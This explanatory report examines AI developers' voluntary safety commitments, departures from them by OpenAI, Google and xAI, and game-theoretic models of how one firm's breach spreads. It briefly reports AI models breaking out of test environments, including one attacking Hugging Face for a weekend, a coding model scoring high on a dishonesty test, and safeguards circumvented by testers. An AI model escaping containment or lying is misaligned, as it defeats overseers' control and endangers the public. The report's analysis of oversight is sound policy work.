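# How visible rule-breaking by leading AI developers affects compliance with voluntary safety commitments

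## What AI developers have promised, and how a breach might spread

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made public promises about how they will test, secure and release those models. People in the field call these promises voluntary commitments because no law required them at the time. The companies wrote most of the detailed rules themselves.

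Several developers have since broken, reinterpreted or weakened parts of what they promised, and the worry is that others will follow. If they do, a broken promise adds more risk than that company's models alone, and a government that relies on voluntary commitments has to worry about the least reliable signatory as well as the average one. But it takes evidence to show that one company's breach leads others to break their promises.

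### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven made voluntary commitments (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies did so that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

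The full July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items:

1. Have insiders and outside experts attack models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.
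4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, including the safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as publishing a report, while others are nearly impossible to check, such as the promise to "prioritise" research. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They don't specify whether that frontier stays where it was in July 2023 or moves up with each release. If it moves, a company whose new models never surpass the best already released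 has promised rather little. The companies intended all eight commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

A larger gap was that the companies promised to red-team their models without explaining how the results would affect the decision to release, as Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company could find a dangerous capability, report it and release the model anyway without breaking the red-teaming promise as written. Ee and O'Brien also doubted how much force the commitments would have without legislation. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that breaks a public promise could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices.

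The next round of commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, dealt directly with the decision to release a model. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and the large American firms. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If a company could not keep the risk below the thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

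That promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 text, but it left the signatories some flexibility. They expected their approaches to change as the science changed, and promised to explain publicly why when that happened. They could also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

### Inside a safety framework

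A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a research group that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by the end of 2025. Ten were among the original Seoul signatories, and the other two were the start-up Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia. METR has a stake in the idea's success, but anyone can check its counts against the published policies.

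OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each, it describes how severe harm could come about and sets thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI has promised not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A second threshold, "Critical", covers worse cases, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that reaches this threshold must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

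Much depends on how OpenAI interprets "meaningful" and "sufficiently" for a given model, because neither word is defined by a number. Some developers do use numerical rules, and METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on scores from standard tests. Outsiders can check a numerical rule more easily, but a model can score below the threshold and still be dangerous in ways the test misses.

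Each developer writes its own framework, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and may rewrite the rules. Outsiders take part only if the developer lets them. The Seoul signatories agreed to take input on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether the companies follow their frameworks. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve policies, but describes them as intentions to set up oversight. All twelve policies also include provisions for revising them, but only eight contain conditions for halting development.

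*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the AI industry remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions, including California with Senate Bill 53, have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The latest promise came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives from six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a short "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the preceding months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached computer systems outside their test environments.

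The accord has four points, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team is to check that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to check them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board is to receive all the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

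Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, so the signatories face no stated penalty for ignoring it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and that they were committed to them either way, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive,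 Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord provides stronger checks than the Seoul text but weaker consequences. It requires an outside auditor, which the Seoul text did not. But none of its four points sets a risk threshold or commits a company to withhold a model. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. The auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board, so a company could fail its audit without its rivals finding out.

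### Breach, evasion and revision

Companies can depart from promises like these in several ways, and critics tend to call all of them "breaking" the promise. Suppose a developer called Larkspur has this rule in its framework: before releasing a new model, Larkspur will have outside experts test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and will publish the results.

A breach is conduct that contradicts the plain wording of a commitment still in force. For example, Larkspur would commit a breach if it released a model in March without any outside test.

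Now suppose that in March Larkspur opens the model to two million paying subscribers as a "research preview" and argues that a preview is not a release. This is an evasion, because the company defends its conduct with an interpretation of the commitment that outside readers dispute.

Larkspur might instead announce in February that from now on outside tests will take place within ninety days after release, explain why, and release the model in March. That would be a revision, an openly announced change that weakens or removes a commitment.

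In every case the public gets the same untested model in March, but Larkspur has treated its commitment differently. The line between a breach and an evasion can blur because it depends on how plainly the commitment was worded, which gives a company that expects trouble a reason to write vaguely. Silent edits are also hard to classify, because a Seoul signatory that quietly deleted a rule from its framework would be breaking its separate promise to explain such changes in public.

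A revision may be honest. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, and a developer can learn that a test measures the wrong thing or that a safeguard does nothing useful. Keeping a bad rule would not make anyone safer. But even an honest revision affects competitors. If Larkspur's revision saves it six weeks per release, every rival that keeps the old rule is six weeks slower by comparison, however candid the announcement was. A revision also comes with published reasons, which a rival's lawyers can reuse. Revisions might spread more easily than breaches, because a breach that causes a scandal also shows other developers how much damage a scandal does.

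### From one departure to the next

The claim that visible rule-breaking undermines compliance has four steps. A developer departs from a commitment, and its rivals notice. This changes what they believe, or what they stand to gain from keeping their own commitments, and they then comply less.

Any of the steps can fail. Larkspur's skipped test might stay secret. Its main rival, Dunmore, might hear about it and not react, because Dunmore's executives had always assumed that Larkspur was cutting corners. Or Dunmore might respond by complying more, advertising its stricter testing to nervous customers and hiring the safety researchers who have just resigned from Larkspur. A change in what Dunmore stands to gain can also change its behavior even if attitudes there stay the same. Its executives may think the skipped test disgraceful and still conclude that they cannot accept being six weeks late.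 A framework can even make this step explicit through a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard depend on what rival developers do.

When all four steps hold, the result is contagion, a fall in one party's compliance caused by seeing another party fail to comply. Most of the difficulty is in showing causation. For example, a third company might release a very strong, very cheap model in February, after which Larkspur drops its outside tests in March and Dunmore drops its own in April. Both may have reacted to the February release, with Dunmore taking a month longer to decide, even though from outside Dunmore would seem to have copied Larkspur. The release would then be a common cause, a shared pressure that makes several firms weaken their rules without any of them copying another.

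To distinguish contagion from shared pressure, we would need to know what Dunmore would have done under the same competitive pressure if Larkspur had kept its rule, which nobody can observe. Dates alone cannot settle the question. Neither can Dunmore's own explanation, since a company can cite its competitors' conduct to justify a decision it made for other reasons. Both causes may also be at work at once. The distinction still matters for policy. If contagion is the main cause, preventing or punishing the first departure protects everyone else's compliance. If the cause is shared pressure, punishing Larkspur would do little to change Dunmore's behavior unless Dunmore also expected a penalty large enough to outweigh the pressure.

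Researchers who study rule-breaking in other settings have names for the beliefs and motives that might carry contagion. (A company has no beliefs of its own, strictly speaking. The beliefs in question are those of the executives, lawyers and safety staff who decide what it does.)

A descriptive norm is a belief about what others in one's position do, and an injunctive norm is a belief about what they approve or disapprove of. A single event can push the two in opposite directions. Dunmore's executives learn from Larkspur's breach that developers do skip tests, and from the outcry afterwards that other developers still think this is wrong.

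Conditional cooperation is the willingness to contribute to a shared good as long as enough others do too. Public trust in AI might be such a good, since every developer benefits from it, including those that didn't pay for careful testing. How many others count as "enough" matters a great deal in a group as small as the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, where one defector is a sixth of the membership.

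Legitimacy is the belief that a rule or an authority deserves to be obeyed, apart from any penalty. An accord that is only "morally binding" depends heavily on legitimacy, though concern for their reputations can also lead companies to comply. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how people make and apply rules. It depends on whether those affected get a hearing, whether the decision-maker is neutral, and whether like cases are treated alike. If a government overlooked Larkspur's skipped test and then publicly censured Dunmore for the same thing, Dunmore's executives might accept that they had broken the rule but no longer believe it deserved their obedience.

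## The record of developers departing from their own safety rules

Nobody keeps a full count of how often AI developers follow their own safety rules. The closest thing is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which covers the oldest promises, the eight White House commitments of 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories, the fifteen from 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024, and found an average score of 52%.

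### How sixteen companies scored

The commitments are worded too loosely to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the White House text. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the testing covers all the risks the White House listed. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met it, and zero if they didn't or if the researchers found no relevant publication. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

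Using the same documents, two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator on whether the company had shown that it kept its commitment. They agreed on 76% of the pairs, and the whole team then settled the rest. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
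| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 52% in the published abstract and 53% in another version. The sixteen scores average 52.5%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right, because with eleven companies at zero and the other five at two-thirds or less, the average could not exceed 21%.) However, the companies never promised to publish their security arrangements. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Meta scored zero because it published nothing that satisfied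 the researchers, but its weights may still have been well guarded. At least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

Scores can also overstate compliance. The average for watermarking was 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The researchers also credited helpful steps even when the company was doing something that worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

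The 52% measures how much an outsider can confirm from what the companies choose to publish, so it is not a compliance rate, and the other 48% is certainly not a breach rate. It may be more useful than a compliance rate for studying whether rule-breaking spreads, since a company can react only to what it can see or find out about its rivals. Companies can also learn about rivals beyond what is published, such as by hiring their staff.

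Compliance with some promises was high. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps market them, and all but Apple described uses for which their models are unsuitable. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let a US government institute test their models. They were also the only companies to show that their red-teaming covered every risk on the list.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored an average of 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

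An earlier, less systematic check reached a similar conclusion. A year after the first signatures, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward people who found flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta did offer rewards, but not for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that even this limited scheme arguably complied, because the promise was so vague.

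### Missed deadlines

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because they set a February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. That month the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, found that most of the sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had fallen short of some part of this commitment, according to a press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025).

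In a 2026 article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes xAI's February 2025 document as a draft made up largely of placeholders. A fuller version came out that August, six months late.

In December 2025, six of the sixteen original signatories, including Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, were still missing from METR's list of companies with published policies. If a signatory promised a document by a certain date and published none, that is a highly visible breach.

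Safety reports on individual models have also come out late. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short public document about what a model does and how its maker tested it. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but it had still not published one a week later. Earlier that year, OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. A late report is a milder failing than a missing one, but people deciding whether to use a model in the weeks after launch can't consult it.

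### The Midas Project's tracking

Many of the more specific accusations since then also come from the Midas Project, whose public tracker, Watchtower, records changes to companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations of them. Gallagher sorts the recent cases into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. The main example of changing them came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also criticizes the frameworks, saying they "have weak teeth."

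A campaign group looks for failures, and nobody keeps a similar record of launches at which a company did everything it had promised. The group's four disputes, from among dozens of model releases, therefore show that departures happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen. Each case also needs checking against what the company itself wrote, because a campaigner's summary can leave out a clause that supports the company.

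### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's misalignment safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the label as a precaution because the model had passed all three of the company's tests for it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the label triggers several duties, listed in a table. One is to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting contrary to its makers' intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment", which is wide use by OpenAI's own staff. The entry has no further condition, but the neighbouring column, which describes the danger, does. There, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get round its controls could threaten them "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy,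 the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a human directing it.

The dispute is about whether those words in one column limit the duty in the next.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring did not prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". In a note, it added that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards for a High model only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions.

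The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability. OpenAI's own safety report also notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. Such persistence is not the same as carrying out an attack with no human in charge, but it would be relevant to a proper test of autonomy.

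Several outside readers rejected the claim that the documents were ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that they didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the researcher Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, came to the same conclusion.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gave a reading more favorable to OpenAI before the dispute began. It concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and that the role of long-range autonomy was unclear. The post harshly criticized OpenAI's honesty, so this reading is unlikely to reflect a bias toward the company. It also noted that the framework allowed OpenAI to cite a model's lack of autonomy when arguing that the model was safe. That suggests a middle reading, in which OpenAI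 could have relied on the model's limited autonomy but still had to make the case in a safeguards report.

This was an evasion. The duty itself has no condition attached, and OpenAI explained its narrower reading only on the day it needed it. But the wording was too muddled to say that OpenAI contradicted a plain commitment.

OpenAI kept much of the rest of its promise. It put safeguards against misuse in place, paid for more than 3,500 hours of attacks on them and gave the American and British government institutes early access. It also disclosed that the British institute had needed only about ten hours to find a way round the safeguards. Any rival could read all this on the day of the launch, along with the admission about monitoring and the argument that it didn't matter. California's attorney general, who enforces the state law that now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks,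 would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends much longer reasoning about a problem. Google published no safety results with the new version, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in force at the time, committed Google to a further risk assessment whenever a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". More than doubling a score looks like a material increase. But the rule required Google to carry out an assessment, not to publish one on launch day. Google had also written that it need not repeat steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate", a qualification that Gallagher's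 account omits.

Google changed its explanation. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the company added that it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. On 19 February, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro and said the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted in Deep Think the week before (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Subscribers had therefore used the core of an unannounced model for seven days. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so its first answer was not exactly false, but it omitted that Deep Think included these upgrades.

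Google DeepMind published the missing results with the new model, in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model had improved at machine-learning research tasks and at hacking, but had not reached any of the capability levels that Google considers critical. The card is dated only "February 2026", so it doesn't show whether Google finished this evaluation before 12 February.

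In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi welcomed the testing but called both the delay and Google's suggestion that its framework hadn't required any testing "unacceptable". Calvin raised the concern that companies that disclose risks will be at a disadvantage if they are scrutinised for it while companies that publish nothing escape criticism.

The case is unresolved. If Google did the full evaluation before the launch, it kept its rule but explained itself badly. If it did the evaluation afterwards, it would have to argue that the old assessment was still good enough for a much stronger model, which would be an evasion at best.

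Noam Brown, a researcher at rival developer OpenAI, wrote publicly that the critics were missing the point. At that stage, people still believed that Deep Think was only a new way of running the old model. Brown argued that anyone willing to use enough computing power could already get similar results from existing models, so developers should test what a model can do with that much computing power in the first place. His technical argument is reasonable, but he was also an employee of one developer responding to a competitor's apparent lapse by questioning the rule.

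Two months later, Google changed the wording. The 2025 text required a new assessment when a model had improved materially, because the improvement might undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, requires one only if the model has improved materially and Google also believes that the improvement could undermine that case. This weakens the requirement, because Google can now acknowledge a large jump in performance and still decide that no full assessment is due. The same update strengthened the framework elsewhere by adding a lower tier of risks for Google to track. The update does not connect the new wording to Deep Think.

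Google has also followed its framework. In November 2025 it published a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which assessed Gemini 3 Pro against the framework.

### xAI's dishonesty limit and Grok Code Fast 1

Both of those disputes depend on loose wording, but xAI's framework of August 2025 set a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they have reason to believe are false. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

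xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models often act on their own, with less supervision than a chatbot gets, so a dishonest one may be more dangerous. There is something to be said for xAI's side, since a test built around conversation may reveal little about a tool that edits software. But that would have been a reason to write an exception into the framework, and xAI had just finished writing it.

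If the rule was as Gallagher describes it, with no exception for coding models, this was a breach, and the clearest of the four cases. That judgment relies on the Midas Project's account of the wording. If the text contains an exception, this was an evasion instead. Rivals could also spot it easily, because they only had to compare two numbers.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher describes as having an "honesty rate of 49%", just below the threshold. Since the limit was on lying, the figure is presumably a rate of dishonesty. A score one point inside the limit could mean that xAI had started to take its rule seriously and worked on the model until it passed. It could also mean that the company had trained towards the test. The score alone can't distinguish the two.

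### The risk tiers missing from GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, its Frontier Governance Framework. California law required the document, so the commitment is not purely voluntary, but the law let OpenAI choose the rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, OpenAI would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each with its own precautions.

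OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned a tier for any of the four dangers. The Midas Project counted this as at least three violations of the law.

OpenAI again replied that it was confident it had complied. It told Fortune that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices lined up with particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older framework and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity, "Critical". But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. Loss of control was already a concern because OpenAI had disclosed in July that models had broken out of their test environment.

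The reply did not explain why the tiers were missing. OpenAI may have assigned them without publishing them, or it may never have assigned them. The Midas Project maintains that the framework requires OpenAI to publish the tiers, in which case omitting them from three consecutive releases was a breach. If the framework requires OpenAI only to assign them, nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied.

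This departure was also harder to see than the others. OpenAI itself drew attention to the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, but in this case a rival would have had to compare each system card with the May policy to notice that something was missing. Fortune's report came out on 14 September, about three months after the first of the releases.

OpenAI's older framework, from April 2025, required it to halt further development of a model that reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. After the July incident, in which a model spent a weekend attacking the AI platform Hugging Face, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that on a plain reading the models involved had already reached that level. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether they had, the company called the incident "unprecedented" but did not answer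 the question, so its rivals could not tell whether the rule had ever taken effect.

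## Models of how one firm's breach changes another's choice

Rivals could see several of these departures, some of them on the day they happened. One simple condition helps keep track of how seeing a breach might change what a rival does. A developer keeps its commitment as long as

g(m) ≤ q(m)·S + n(m)

Here m is the number of rivals the company has seen break the rule, and g is what it would gain by breaking the rule too. The term q is its executives' estimate of the chance that someone would sanction it, and S is the loss it would suffer from the sanction. The weight the executives give to the norm is n, meaning how much they would give up to avoid doing something they think is wrong.

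Rivalry changes g. If Larkspur saves six weeks by skipping its outside tests, Dunmore loses more sales by continuing its own. Learning about weak enforcement changes q, because if Larkspur goes unpunished, Dunmore's executives may conclude that they would too. Norms and legitimacy affect n, which falls if the executives decide that developers no longer take the rule seriously or that nobody applies it fairly.

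The numbers below are invented. They could be in millions of dollars, except for q, which is a probability.

| What Dunmore has seen | g | q | S | n | q·S + n | Dunmore's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | Complies |
| One unpunished breach | 14 | 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 12 | Breaks the rule |
| One punished breach | 14 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | Complies |
| Two punished breaches | 18 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | Breaks the rule |

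Dunmore breaks its commitment after Larkspur's unpunished breach only because g rises and q and n fall. It would have complied if only g had risen (14 against 15) or if only q and n had fallen (10 against 12). Punishing Larkspur keeps Dunmore compliant here because it stops q and n from falling, but it doesn't give Dunmore back its six weeks. After a second breach, that competitive loss is large enough on its own to make Dunmore break its commitment, and only a sanction of 26 or more would keep it compliant.

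The gain also depends on things other than m. If a common cause, such as a third company's cheap new model, raised the gain from 10 to 16 before any company had broken its promises, Larkspur and Dunmore would both break theirs, assuming they had the same numbers.

### Thresholds among six developers

In the example, Dunmore stops complying after one unpunished breach or two punished ones. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person sees the benefits of joining them as greater than the drawbacks. His main illustration was a riot, in which one person breaks a window unprompted, a second joins after seeing one rioter, a third after seeing two, and so on.

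If six developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 breaches, the first breaks its promise without any example to follow. That breach is enough for the second developer, two are enough for the third, and eventually all six have broken their promises. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first developer breaks its promise, because each of the others needs to see at least two breaches.

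The average threshold is almost the same in the two cases, 2.5 in the first and 2.67 in the second. Anyone who saw only the outcomes would probably call the first industry reckless and the second responsible except for one rogue firm. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members are like from what the group does. Macy and Evtushenko write in *Threshold Models Revised* that his article shifted attention from the average level of interest in acting to how that interest is distributed.

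The number of breaches prevented therefore depends on which developer becomes more steadfast. Making the second one slightly harder to tip prevents five breaches, while doing the same for the last one prevents only its own. The protection is also fragile, because if competitive pressure alone pushed any one of the other five to break its promise, there would be two breaches and the cascade would run through all six.

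Granovetter thought "contagion" was the wrong word for his model because the model involves more than imitation. For instance, a rioter's chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. In the compliance condition, this means that q falls as m rises. This effect carries over poorly to AI, because a regulator can investigate six companies at once, while police can't arrest a whole crowd. The simple model also counts every breach equally, though a breach by OpenAI would presumably influence other developers more than one by a small start-up. Nor does it allow a firm to return to compliance after a breach.

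### Races between safe and unsafe developers

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given, whereas models of AI races start from what each developer earns. Several of these models use evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players compete and tend to copy the strategies that earn more.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides the baseline model. Two developers race towards a large prize, B, which takes W rounds of safe work to reach. In each round a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and proceeds at a faster speed, s. A developer that always plays unsafe runs a risk, p, of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

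When the race is short, the prize dwarfs everything else. Each developer's average payoff per round, in units of B/W, is then approximately:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safe play only if its payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe rival add up to more than those of unsafe play, which requires p above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because the developers would be better off if they all played safe but end up playing unsafe.

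The table also shows when one developer's breach would change the other's choice. At a setback risk of 0.5, unsafe play earns 0.75 against a safe rival, compared with 0.5 for safe play, and it also earns more against an unsafe rival. Dunmore would therefore break the rule whatever Larkspur did. At a risk of 0.7, unsafe play earns only 0.45 against a safe rival, so Dunmore would keep the rule if Larkspur did. But against an unsafe rival, unsafe play earns 0.225 and safe play earns nothing, so Dunmore would follow Larkspur in breaking it. Dunmore's choice starts to depend on Larkspur's at a risk of 0.67, which means that for most of the dilemma zone the model predicts widespread unsafe play without any contagion.

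Han and colleagues also included a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. This strategy did not change the overall outcome in short races. In long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, the prospect of being copied by a rival helped deter unsafe play. Adding more developers enlarged the dilemma zone, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

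These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has no counterpart to n, so moral objections to a breach never restrain its developers. It also measures social welfare by the developers' own average payoffs. It therefore counts unsafe play as the better outcome for society when the risk is low enough, which would not follow if most of the harm fell on the public. The paper does test setbacks that spread to other developers, and the zones stay the same in short races.

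The newest version of the model, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), gives copying a larger role. The paper compares four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one after opening safe and the other after opening unsafe. When two copiers race each other, they stay safe throughout if both open safe and unsafe throughout if both open unsafe, even though they all follow the same rule after the first round.

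With the reference settings, always playing unsafe did best when the maximum setback risk was 10%, starting unsafe and then copying the opponent did best at 60%, and starting safe and then copying the opponent did best at 90%. The model was built to interpret an experiment in which people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies.

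### Commitments backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds voluntary commitments to the baseline model, in which developers promise nothing. Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to working safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one of them then works unsafely, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does this also loses some speed. A developer that never commits can work unsafely without sanction.

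Five strategies compete:

- commit, keep the promise if the partner also commits, and punish a partner that cheats;
- commit and keep the promise on the same terms, but never punish;
- commit and then cheat;
- refuse to commit and play unsafe;
- refuse to commit but play safe anyway.

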